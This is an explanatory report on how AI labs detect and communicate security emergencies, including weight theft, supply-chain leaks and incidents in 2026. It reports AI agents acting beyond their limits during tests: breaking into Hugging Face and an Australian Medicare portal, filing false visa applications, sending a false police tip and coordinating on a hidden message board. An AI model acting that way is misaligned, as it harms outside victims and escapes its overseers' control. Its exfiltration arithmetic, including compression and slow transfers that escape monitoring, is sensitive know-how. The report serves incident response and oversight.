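# How AI labs raise the alarm: communication and incident response in security emergencies

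## What is a security emergency at an AI lab, and who needs to be told?

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes call them "frontier developers". A security emergency at a lab is an event that endangers its models, its systems or other people, and that can get worse until the people who can limit the damage know about it. Many of those people work outside the lab. For example, another company has to be told about an intruder on its servers before it can lock them out, and the police have to be told that a tip is false before they can discard it.

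Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 episodes in which AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on a computer, often with little supervision) did something unauthorised during training or testing. About half reached an outside party. These figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, whose own tally is more than 80. A seller of security services has some interest in a high number, so the count of the labs' own disclosures is safer to use.

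In US federal documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" (SI) means AI. An executive order told agencies to use the term in their official writing, except in statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* (2026). An "SI agent" in federal guidance is an AI agent, and the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), which the White House announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force on AI.

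### Model weights, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are stored in files. Anyone with those files and enough suitable computers can run the model without its developer.

A lab can close the account of a customer it catches doing harm, because every request passes through computers the lab controls. It can't shut off a stolen copy of a model this way, because the copy can run without contacting the lab. Police might seize one machine that holds the copy, but nobody can tell from the seized files how many duplicates exist, so nobody can establish that the last one is gone. To be useful, a warning therefore has to come while exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of data out of a lab's systems) is still under way.

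Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and the weights are the result. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that a thief gets the model's capabilities without doing the research. Many of the safeguards are also in the weights, so anyone with a copy can try to train them away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens the risks of a stolen model to those of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights on purpose. However, a thief may not apply any of the mitigations and has no reputation or business to protect.

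Two other kinds of loss are often called theft. One is the loss of algorithmic insights, the know-how behind better models. These are scattered across source code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of them away, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Weights are a single digital object, so they are easier to take whole, but defenders also know exactly what to watch. The other is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026) reported that senior US officials described this as "stealing" in July 2026. But distillation doesn't remove the original weights from the lab, and the lab can still shut the accounts used for it.

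### Four kinds of emergency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. That is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a lab may not know of one or may not disclose it. The example here is therefore hypothetical. A security engineer notices at night that someone is using an employee's stolen password to copy files from the storage that holds an unreleased model. In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out to catalogue the ways an attacker could get to a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, gives the total as 38 distinct lines of attack.

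Misuse is harmful use of a model by an outsider, through an ordinary account, stolen credentials or a stolen copy. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a state that uses many accounts with one AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. In such a case, the lab's own systems may be working perfectly. Its account records contain evidence that the people under attack may not know exists.

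An attacker can also reach a lab or its customers by compromising a supplier. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to incident response, includes the case of a vendor whose software reaches customers with the attacker's changes already in it. A smaller case from October 2026 involved OpenCode, a coding tool that stores its users' access keys to AI models. OpenCode told some users that their keys to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others, had leaked. It put the share affected at 1.4%, and some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. This account comes from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* (2026), which relays a sponsored article, so the evidence is thin. In such cases, only the company that issued a key can cancel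 it, and the account holder who has to ask may not know about the leak. *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) reports that participants at the NIST workshop wanted contracts to cover this problem, with clauses on incident notification and vendors' duties.

In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. During tests in May and August 2026, an Anthropic model acted outside its practice environment and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Although nobody had hacked anything, the department needed to know that the applications it had received were false.

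The same event can be a different kind of emergency for each group involved. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Hugging Face's users each needed a different message. For OpenAI, this was a control incident. For Hugging Face, it was an intrusion, and *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* (Metz, 2026) reports that the company at first knew only that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. For Hugging Face's users, it was the compromise of a supplier. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* (2026) describes an alert that the breach had exposed user credentials and internal datasets.

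### The AI system as target and as source

The term "control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices issued on 16 October 2026 by three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance contrasts it with the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, which in federal law covers an event that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates security policies or the law. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target.

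An incident can be both a control incident and a computer security breach, as when an agent breaks into someone's servers. But an agent can also cause a control incident without breaching computer security, for example by making an unauthorised payment, contacting an outsider or moving a piece of machinery. A control incident need not affect anything outside the lab.

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition. This distinction is reasonable for engineers, who need to know whether to look for an intruder or for a fault in their own controls. It is harder to apply during an incident because, as the article that Lebanon24 relayed objects, an agent's intent is usually unknown then, and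 an investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. The TechRadar columnist adds that the guidance addresses organisations that train and test agents, whereas the victims on the public list were doing neither when the agents reached them. Both objections have merit, because a company whose database an agent has entered without permission needs the same warning whether or not somebody told the agent to go there.

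For communication, control incidents differ from ordinary break-ins mainly in who holds the evidence. A company that suffers an ordinary break-in can examine its own systems and decide whom to call. After a control incident, the best record of what happened may be in the logs of the lab that caused it, and the victim may not know which lab to ask.

These categories are still changing. In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories, attacks on AI and harm from AI, and put both misuse and malfunction in the second. By November NIST was considering a similar division for its general guide and a separate document on agents that act outside their task, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026).

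The October guidance also defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an engineer might discover, just before a test begins, that a machine meant to be isolated has a live internet connection. There is no victim to notify, but other labs may have made the same mistake, and Hoefer argues that a collection of such reports can reveal which controls repeatedly come close to failing. He also recognises that a lab might hesitate to write one, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a frank account of what engineers knew and when. This explains the interest in a safe harbour, a rule that limits the legal consequences of reporting an incident promptly and candidly.

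### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities, although people often use "incident reporting" for any message about an incident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading labs, presented these slides at the NIST workshop on 14 May.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
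|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Exchange of safety-relevant knowledge | Formal notice of a qualifying incident to a designated authority | Containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After the incident, within a set time | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
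| Direction | Two-way or many-way | One-way, usually from industry to an authority | Two-way or many-way |
| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the imagined theft, the lab is doing incident response when it asks its cloud provider to cut the connection. It is doing incident reporting when it notifies a government office some days later, and information sharing when it describes the thief's methods to other labs. The three messages have different readers and need different amounts of certainty. A suspicion is enough reason to ask the provider to cut the connection, but a formal report has to withstand later scrutiny.

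This scheme treats warning a victim as part of incident response. A lab could therefore report to a regulator on time while the company its agent broke into still doesn't know about the break-in. The Forum cautions against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. It also cautions against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That concern is reasonable, but it also serves the interests of the Forum's member companies, which would have to meet the deadlines.

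### Who can do something with a warning

The lab's own security staff need to know first. They verify that an incident has occurred, preserve evidence, limit the damage and look for the cause. Nelson and colleagues note that the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service may belong to the leadership, so an executive has to be reachable. Lawyers can work out whom the lab is obliged to notify, and press staff can prepare in case journalists hear of the incident from someone else. If an intruder may be reading the lab's email or chat, all these people need an out-of-band channel, meaning one that does not depend on the systems that may be compromised.

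A cloud provider can block traffic or deactivate a service if its contract allows it. It may notice an attack before the lab does, because it can compare events across many customers. It also has privileged access to the lab's systems, so an intruder or disloyal employee at the provider would endanger the lab.

Once told, victims can change passwords, close the route the intruder used and keep logs they would otherwise delete. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the October guidance asks labs to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including anyone whose systems it used only to reach another target. It also asks labs to give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts. Other labs, if told, can search their own records for the same attacker or check whether their agents could get past the same control.

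Police can investigate, and they may already know the attacker. Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Preparedness* (2026), a guide for business leaders, suggests that a company get to know its local FBI office before an incident, because law enforcement may be able to describe an attacking group's methods and past conduct. Cyber agencies such as CISA can warn organisations unknown to the lab. Regulators can help less in the first hours, but they can compare reports from several labs and spot patterns that no single lab could see. A public announcement reaches victims nobody has identified and lets outside experts check the lab's account. It may also reach the attacker, which is one reason to tell affected parties privately first.

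A warning doesn't help if nobody reads it. FedScoop's opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which an analyst spots a stolen account in use but doesn't know who can approve disabling it, and the notice to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence the partner needs. The usual remedy is a point of contact, meaning a named person or staffed desk, known in advance, that can receive an urgent warning and act on it. A tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in a simulated incident, is an inexpensive way to find out whether such a contact exists.

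### Three intervals

Saying that a lab "took two months" to raise the alarm can mean several things, so it helps to measure three intervals separately: from the event to its detection, from detection to the lab's first private message to the affected party or authority, and from that message to public disclosure. The second interval is the notification delay.

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected it 72 days later, in late September, according to the TechRadar column. The company notified the department in early October, and the public found out that same month. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so better monitoring would have saved weeks, compared with only days for faster notification.

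The same column states that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. That figure combines the time OpenAI took to detect the breach with the time it then took to report it, so it doesn't show which of the two was slow. It also matters which interval a target covers. The FBI's new cyber strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners "from days to hours and from hours to minutes", in FedScoop's words, but this would not reduce the time a threat goes undetected.

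The steps also don't always come in order. Hugging Face detected an intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible.

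## How much time is there once model weights are being stolen?

A lab has to stop a theft of model weights before the copy is complete. The time it has depends on the size of the file and the speed of the thief's connection. On a fast connection, it may have about two hours.

### The arithmetic

A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to move it. A slower connection takes proportionally longer.

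| Connection speed | 1 byte per parameter (1 terabyte) | 4 bits per parameter (half a terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |

Labs rarely publish the size of their models, but Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the leading ones already needed terabytes of storage, so 1 terabyte is a fair round number. The right-hand column matters because models still perform decently with each parameter rounded to 4 bits, and the RAND team advised labs to assume that a thief would take this smaller version. They added that even part of a model, perhaps a quarter of the weights, might provide dangerous capabilities.

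Compression could shorten the transfer further. A thief can compress the weights more than a company serving the model to customers would, because the thief doesn't need a copy that runs efficiently and can repair a badly degraded one later with some extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated that this could cut a slow, hidden transfer from months to days. They tested the full process only on small open models, so the figure for a leading model is an extrapolation, although they saw signs that larger models compress better.

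A thief may also choose to go slowly, because a sudden flood of outgoing data is easy to notice. Brown and colleagues describe this trade-off with a simple formula: if the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed after T days is (1 − p)^T. Suppose p is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration. A transfer that takes 100 days then escapes notice about 13% of the time, and one that takes 10 days escapes about 82% of the time. Anything that slows the copy down therefore gives the lab's monitoring more chances to work. (None of this applies to an insider who can plug in a drive, since a terabyte fits in a pocket.)

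The deadline for reporting an incident to an authority can be 24 hours, 72 hours or 5 days, depending on the rule. The following comparison optimistically assumes that the lab notices the theft, and the reporting clock starts, as soon as the theft begins. At 1 gigabit or 100 megabits a second, the thief has the whole terabyte before the shortest deadline expires. At 10 megabits a second, the thief has 11% of it after 24 hours, 32% after 72 hours and 54% after 5 days. If the thief takes the 4-bit version at that speed, the copy is complete about nine hours before the 5-day deadline.

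A lab could meet every one of these deadlines and still lose the model, because the deadlines serve oversight and the official who reads the report can't disconnect the lab's servers. Only the lab's own engineers can do that, along with those of its cloud provider if the contract allows it. To save the weights, someone on the inside has to spot the transfer and have the authority to cut the connection at once. At 1 gigabit a second, more than a fifth of the file would be copied during half an hour spent looking for an executive. Acting on a false alarm would interrupt service or a training run, which is expensive but temporary. That is a good argument for giving the night shift this authority in advance.

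### What RAND recommended in 2024, and what came after

Most discussion of protecting weights still uses the vocabulary of the 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. They interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by resources, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds for spotting or stopping a theft |
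|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff who can contain a simple breach; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A response team on call at all hours; reports to law enforcement of severe breaches, including suspected ones |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Automatic alerts for unusual traffic; decoy weight files that set off an alarm |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that caps all outgoing data; an alert for any traffic outside known patterns |
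| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

*Securing AI Model Weights* introduces the round-the-clock response team at SL2, the second-lowest level, so it treats the team as a basic measure. It describes SL5 as out of reach in 2024 and says that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts consulted mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

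One of the sharpest disputes among the experts was over the cap on outgoing data, which some called incredibly useful and others said would severely harm legitimate use. Nevo and colleagues give 5% of the size of the weights per year as an example of a cap at SL4. For the 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. A full copy would take 20 years to send, and a copy compressed to a tenth of the size would take two. But customers' answers have to leave through the same connection, and 13 kilobits a second is fewer than 300 words of uncompressed text a second, shared among everyone that installation serves.

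Later work has mostly supported caps on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) repeats the basic argument that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. It also shows that ordinary language compresses extremely well, generally better than weights do, so a lab could tighten the cap and still deliver its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a lab that already limits outgoing data in some form. The compression results of Brown and colleagues weaken the case for caps, because a cap protects less if the weights can be compressed into a smaller file than the lab assumed. The RAND team had anticipated this and told labs to assume the weights could be compressed to at most a tenth of their size on disk, and preferably to assume even less.

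The most direct successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose technical contributors include security engineers from the leading labs. The draft puts the weights in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections, and physically limits how much data can leave an enclave. This limit is unusually valuable here because it should hold even if every other measure fails, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and lists the problem as an open question.

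The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The plan is for future models and doesn't help protect those that labs hold now. The draft leaves out measures specific to AI systems that try to copy themselves out, although the Task Force expects many of the defences against states to work there too. It covers only SL5, and mainly the measures that take years to prepare, so a lab that wants to know what its response team should look like would still start with the 2024 report.

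### What a lab can still do after a theft

Nevo and colleagues excluded how to limit harm after a theft from their scope. The main steps can still be inferred from how thefts and investigations work, and nearly all of them require help from outside the lab.

To confirm what the thief took, investigators can check the lab's logs, which should show which account opened the weights and when, provided the intruder couldn't edit them. The RAND benchmarks include logs that nobody can alter. The cloud provider's network records can show how much data left and where it went, so the lab has to ask the provider to preserve them before they are routinely deleted. Investigators also need to know whether the thief took the decryption keys, because an encrypted copy is useless without them, and how much of the model was taken. According to Nevo and colleagues, it is unclear whether 1% of a model is of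 any use to a thief, so a transfer that stopped there may be much less serious than one that reached a quarter.

**Revoking credentials** locks the thief out of the lab but doesn't affect the weights already copied. It is still urgent, because someone who stole one model may come back for the next. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends preparing for rapid revocation within an established incident-response workflow. Some credentials will belong to contractors or to services that other companies run, and those companies have to cancel them.

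**Tracing copies.** Brown and colleagues compared three defences: making weights harder to compress, making them harder to find, and hiding a forensic watermark in them, a pattern that identifies where a copy came from. They preferred the watermark, which added little overhead and was reasonably robust. But the lab has to insert it before the theft and can only check for it once it has the suspect file. To get that file, it needs a website that agrees to hand over an upload, or police who have seized a machine. If the thief keeps the weights private and only offers answers through an app, the lab can compare those answers with its own model's, but a match is weaker evidence because a model trained on the lab's outputs would also give similar answers.

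**Finding a running copy.** The thief needs specialised chips to run the model and may rent them, as many people do. In that case the lab can, in principle, ask compute providers (companies that rent out these chips) to find the copy and shut it down.

The search is hard in practice because the provider might be looking for a single rented server among many thousands. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole 1-terabyte model. The lab could supply a digital fingerprint of the stolen file, but it won't match if the thief changes even one number in the file. Encryption or the provider's own privacy commitments may also prevent it from seeing what a customer is running. The lab can help most by supplying the network addresses that received the data, the dates and the file size, which the provider can check against new accounts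 and large uploads.

After a match, the provider still needs grounds to act, either in its terms of service or from a court, and a provider in another country may need a request from its own authorities. A thief who wants to run thousands of copies at once is easier to find because that takes many servers, but a state with its own data centres doesn't have to rent any. Compute providers can therefore help most against criminals who rent machines in a cooperative country, and are almost no help against the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop.

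Under the SL2 benchmark, labs report severe breaches to law enforcement even when they only suspect one. This is sensible for model weights, since confirming a theft may take weeks. The police can seek seizures and court orders, and intelligence agencies may be able to learn where the copy went. Defenders, such as hospitals and the companies that maintain widely used software, need to know what the model can do, for instance whether it finds unknown flaws in common software, and whether the thief can remove its safeguards. They can't do much if they only know that a theft has occurred. The lab has test results on both questions and has to decide how much to release without also advertising the model's uses to criminals. It could also let defenders use the same model to find and fix flaws before the thief finds them.

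### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights, but other models have leaked. Nevo and colleagues count one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite press reports on Meta's language model in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, Meta to researchers and Mistral to early customers, so neither case shows that anyone has broken into a lab and taken weights that the lab had not shared.

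In late 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September, said on a podcast that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he put his confidence at 90%. He claimed that China could steal the labs' advances at any time, not that it had already done so. His job was research on training models, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, so he would know how carefully his colleagues handled weights but not necessarily what counter-intelligence staff had found. The same article quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who called the statement really irresponsible.

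After the November elections, Rob Wiblin went further in an episode of the podcast he hosts for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He said it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from US companies. He gave no evidence there, and claimed only that it was possible.

In September 2026 the FBI, NSA and CISA accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" theft, but CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* makes clear that they meant only copying models through their outputs. If the agencies had evidence of stolen weights that they were willing to publish, their advisory would have been a natural place for it. CNN does cite evidence that people are trying to steal weights. A report by Google's threat intelligence group found that hackers were increasingly going after AI companies' models and source code,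 and it described weights as a high-value target.

None of this rules out a theft that has stayed secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to the RAND team said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So Coxon and Wiblin could be right, but neither has offered anything an outsider could check, such as a file with a lab's watermark.

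## How quickly were victims and authorities told in the incidents of 2026?

Labs' reaction times are much better documented for control incidents than for thefts of weights. During 2026, labs had to tell a software company, a national health agency, a police department and several others that an AI agent had entered their systems or sent them something false. The first message went out from nine days to more than four months after the event, and in one case may have taken over a year.

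### The Hugging Face breach

A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the fullest account of who knew what about the July breach, with many events timed to the minute. The agents responsible were taking a test of hacking ability.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that an internal system the agents used had been compromised at administrator level. They took the system offline the same day, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response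 did not yet know about the message board or realise why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse, because a person looked at the activity, understood roughly where it came from and let it continue.

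OpenAI did warn one outside company quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the compromise, it told JFrog, the maker of the affected software, about the flaw the agents had used. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws, so whoever finds one usually knows where to send the report and what to include, but there was no such routine for telling an outside organization that an AI agent had broken into its systems.

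The break-in at Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, and the company detected it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so within about four days of the start. The company didn't know whose agents were responsible, but it announced that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and promised to contact affected parties directly. It had also gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

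OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI says it had not yet connected the attack with its own tests.

OpenAI made the connection three days later. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the attack, and that its own investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service.

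OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Some accounts give 20 July, which is the date of the private message. OpenAI's report distinguishes the two, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) appeared on the 21st.

OpenAI detected a problem eight days after the break-in began, told Hugging Face a day later and told the public a day after that. A notification delay of one day is very good, but this was an easy case because Hugging Face had already found the intruder, stopped the attack and published a description of it. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, the credentials would still have given OpenAI a reason to call on 20 July. But Hugging Face would only then have started removing the intruder's access, a week after the worst of the damage, and would have had no investigation of its own to compare with OpenAI's findings.

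The figure of eight days also depends on counting from the alert of 19 July. OpenAI had evidence of agents breaking their limits two weeks before the break-in, or more than six weeks before if the May observation counts. Those were separate events and could not have prompted a warning to Hugging Face about this breach, but a lab can learn from such events that its next test is unsafe. OpenAI has since installed monitoring that examines agents' written reasoning, and it estimates that this would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that estimate with hindsight, knowing what to look for.

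### What the August reports left open

OpenAI's report appeared on 26 August, alongside one by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) tries to explain why the agents acted as they did. The researchers had spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

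Their work doesn't establish who knew what and when. Greenblatt (2026), in a post about the findings, says OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, while the published report covers 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the signs in May and the week in which the two companies found each other. The independent evidence is therefore about the agents' behaviour, and the timeline of alerts and calls depends on OpenAI's account, except for the parts Hugging Face saw for itself.

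The main unanswered questions are what the staff who let the test continue in June knew, whom they told, and whether anyone more senior could have overruled them. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. Its planned improvements include a clearer rule on who coordinates notices to affected parties, which suggests that the rule was not clear enough in July.

METR has since argued that independent investigators need deep access, including the ability to run the models and interview staff. The Decoder reports that METR also sees value in narrower first investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner. Communication would be a good subject for one of these, because an investigator could reconstruct the alerts, messages and calls without running any model.

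Because OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, it later had to make small changes to its public statement. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a reconstruction on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI added the limited use of four accounts on outside services and explained that certain incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Irregular were separate. These changes did not affect what Hugging Face most needed to know on 20 July, which was whose agents had attacked it.

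### The Medicare breach

Australia waited much longer to be told. On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Canberra, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, which also quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

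Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face incident.

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, make this the best-documented notification of the year. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in Australian time:

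- **By 12 August**, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally.
- **10 September, 2:42 am.** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email that day.
- **11 September, 2:12 pm.** Staff found it during a daily sweep of the inbox, about 35 hours after it arrived.
- **14 September.** After the weekend, the agency began checking whether the flaw was real, and its analysts continued overnight.
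- **15 September.** With help from its penetration testers (staff who test systems by attacking them), the agency confirmed the flaw.

The agency also reported the incident to Australia's national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

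It therefore took 92 days for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI spent up to 54 of those days unaware of the event and at least 29 aware of it but silent towards the victim. The other nine passed inside the Australian government. (The usual figure of 84 days to the first notice combines an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email. In Australian time it was 83.)

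Albanese complained about the public mailbox as well as the delay. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, he calls the manner of the notification unacceptable. OpenAI could reply that it used the address Services Australia had set up for security reports, and an agency with a round-the-clock operations centre might be expected to check it more than once a day. But the email was about a known company's agent that had already broken into a government server, and OpenAI, unlike a member of the public who finds a bug, had options besides the mailbox.

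Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports. By then OpenAI's security team had had the incident on file for about three weeks. It is unclear whether Altman knew. If he did, he could have told Marles in person about a week before the email. If he didn't, OpenAI had not told its chief executive about an intrusion into a foreign government's system before he met that government's deputy leader.

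The tabled messages show that Australian government staff were meanwhile worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. In the two weeks between the email and the prime minister's statement, the agency confirmed the flaw and worked on fixing it. That was a reasonable use of a private period before disclosure, and such a period would have been just as useful in August.

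### Anthropic's searches of its own records

In July, Anthropic searched for similar incidents, and on the 30th it disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traced the misconfigured tests back to April, so the oldest intrusion may have gone undetected for about three months.

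The search came days after OpenAI's announcement. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked Anthropic when it had learned of each incident, and whether it had found out only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. In a follow-up, the office complained that Anthropic had not answered another question about whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity, such as unexpected outgoing traffic, before 23 July. It also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs, and whose job it was to read them.

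These questions matter because an outside evaluator adds another party that could notify the victim. The evaluator may be able to see the traffic leaving a test, while the lab has the transcript of what its agent was trying to do, and the victim sees only an intruder. If the evaluator and the lab each assume the other is watching, nobody tells the victim. Google and Meta have also reported cases involving Irregular, so several labs face this problem. A contract that names who monitors the traffic and who notifies the victim would help.

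In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in that its July search had missed. An early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) explains that the first review had overlooked a separate batch of transcripts. The public therefore learned of the oldest case last, about eight months after it happened. The missed case is a reason to be cautious about any lab's statement that a search found nothing more, including Anthropic's later statement that it had found no further incidents of that severity.

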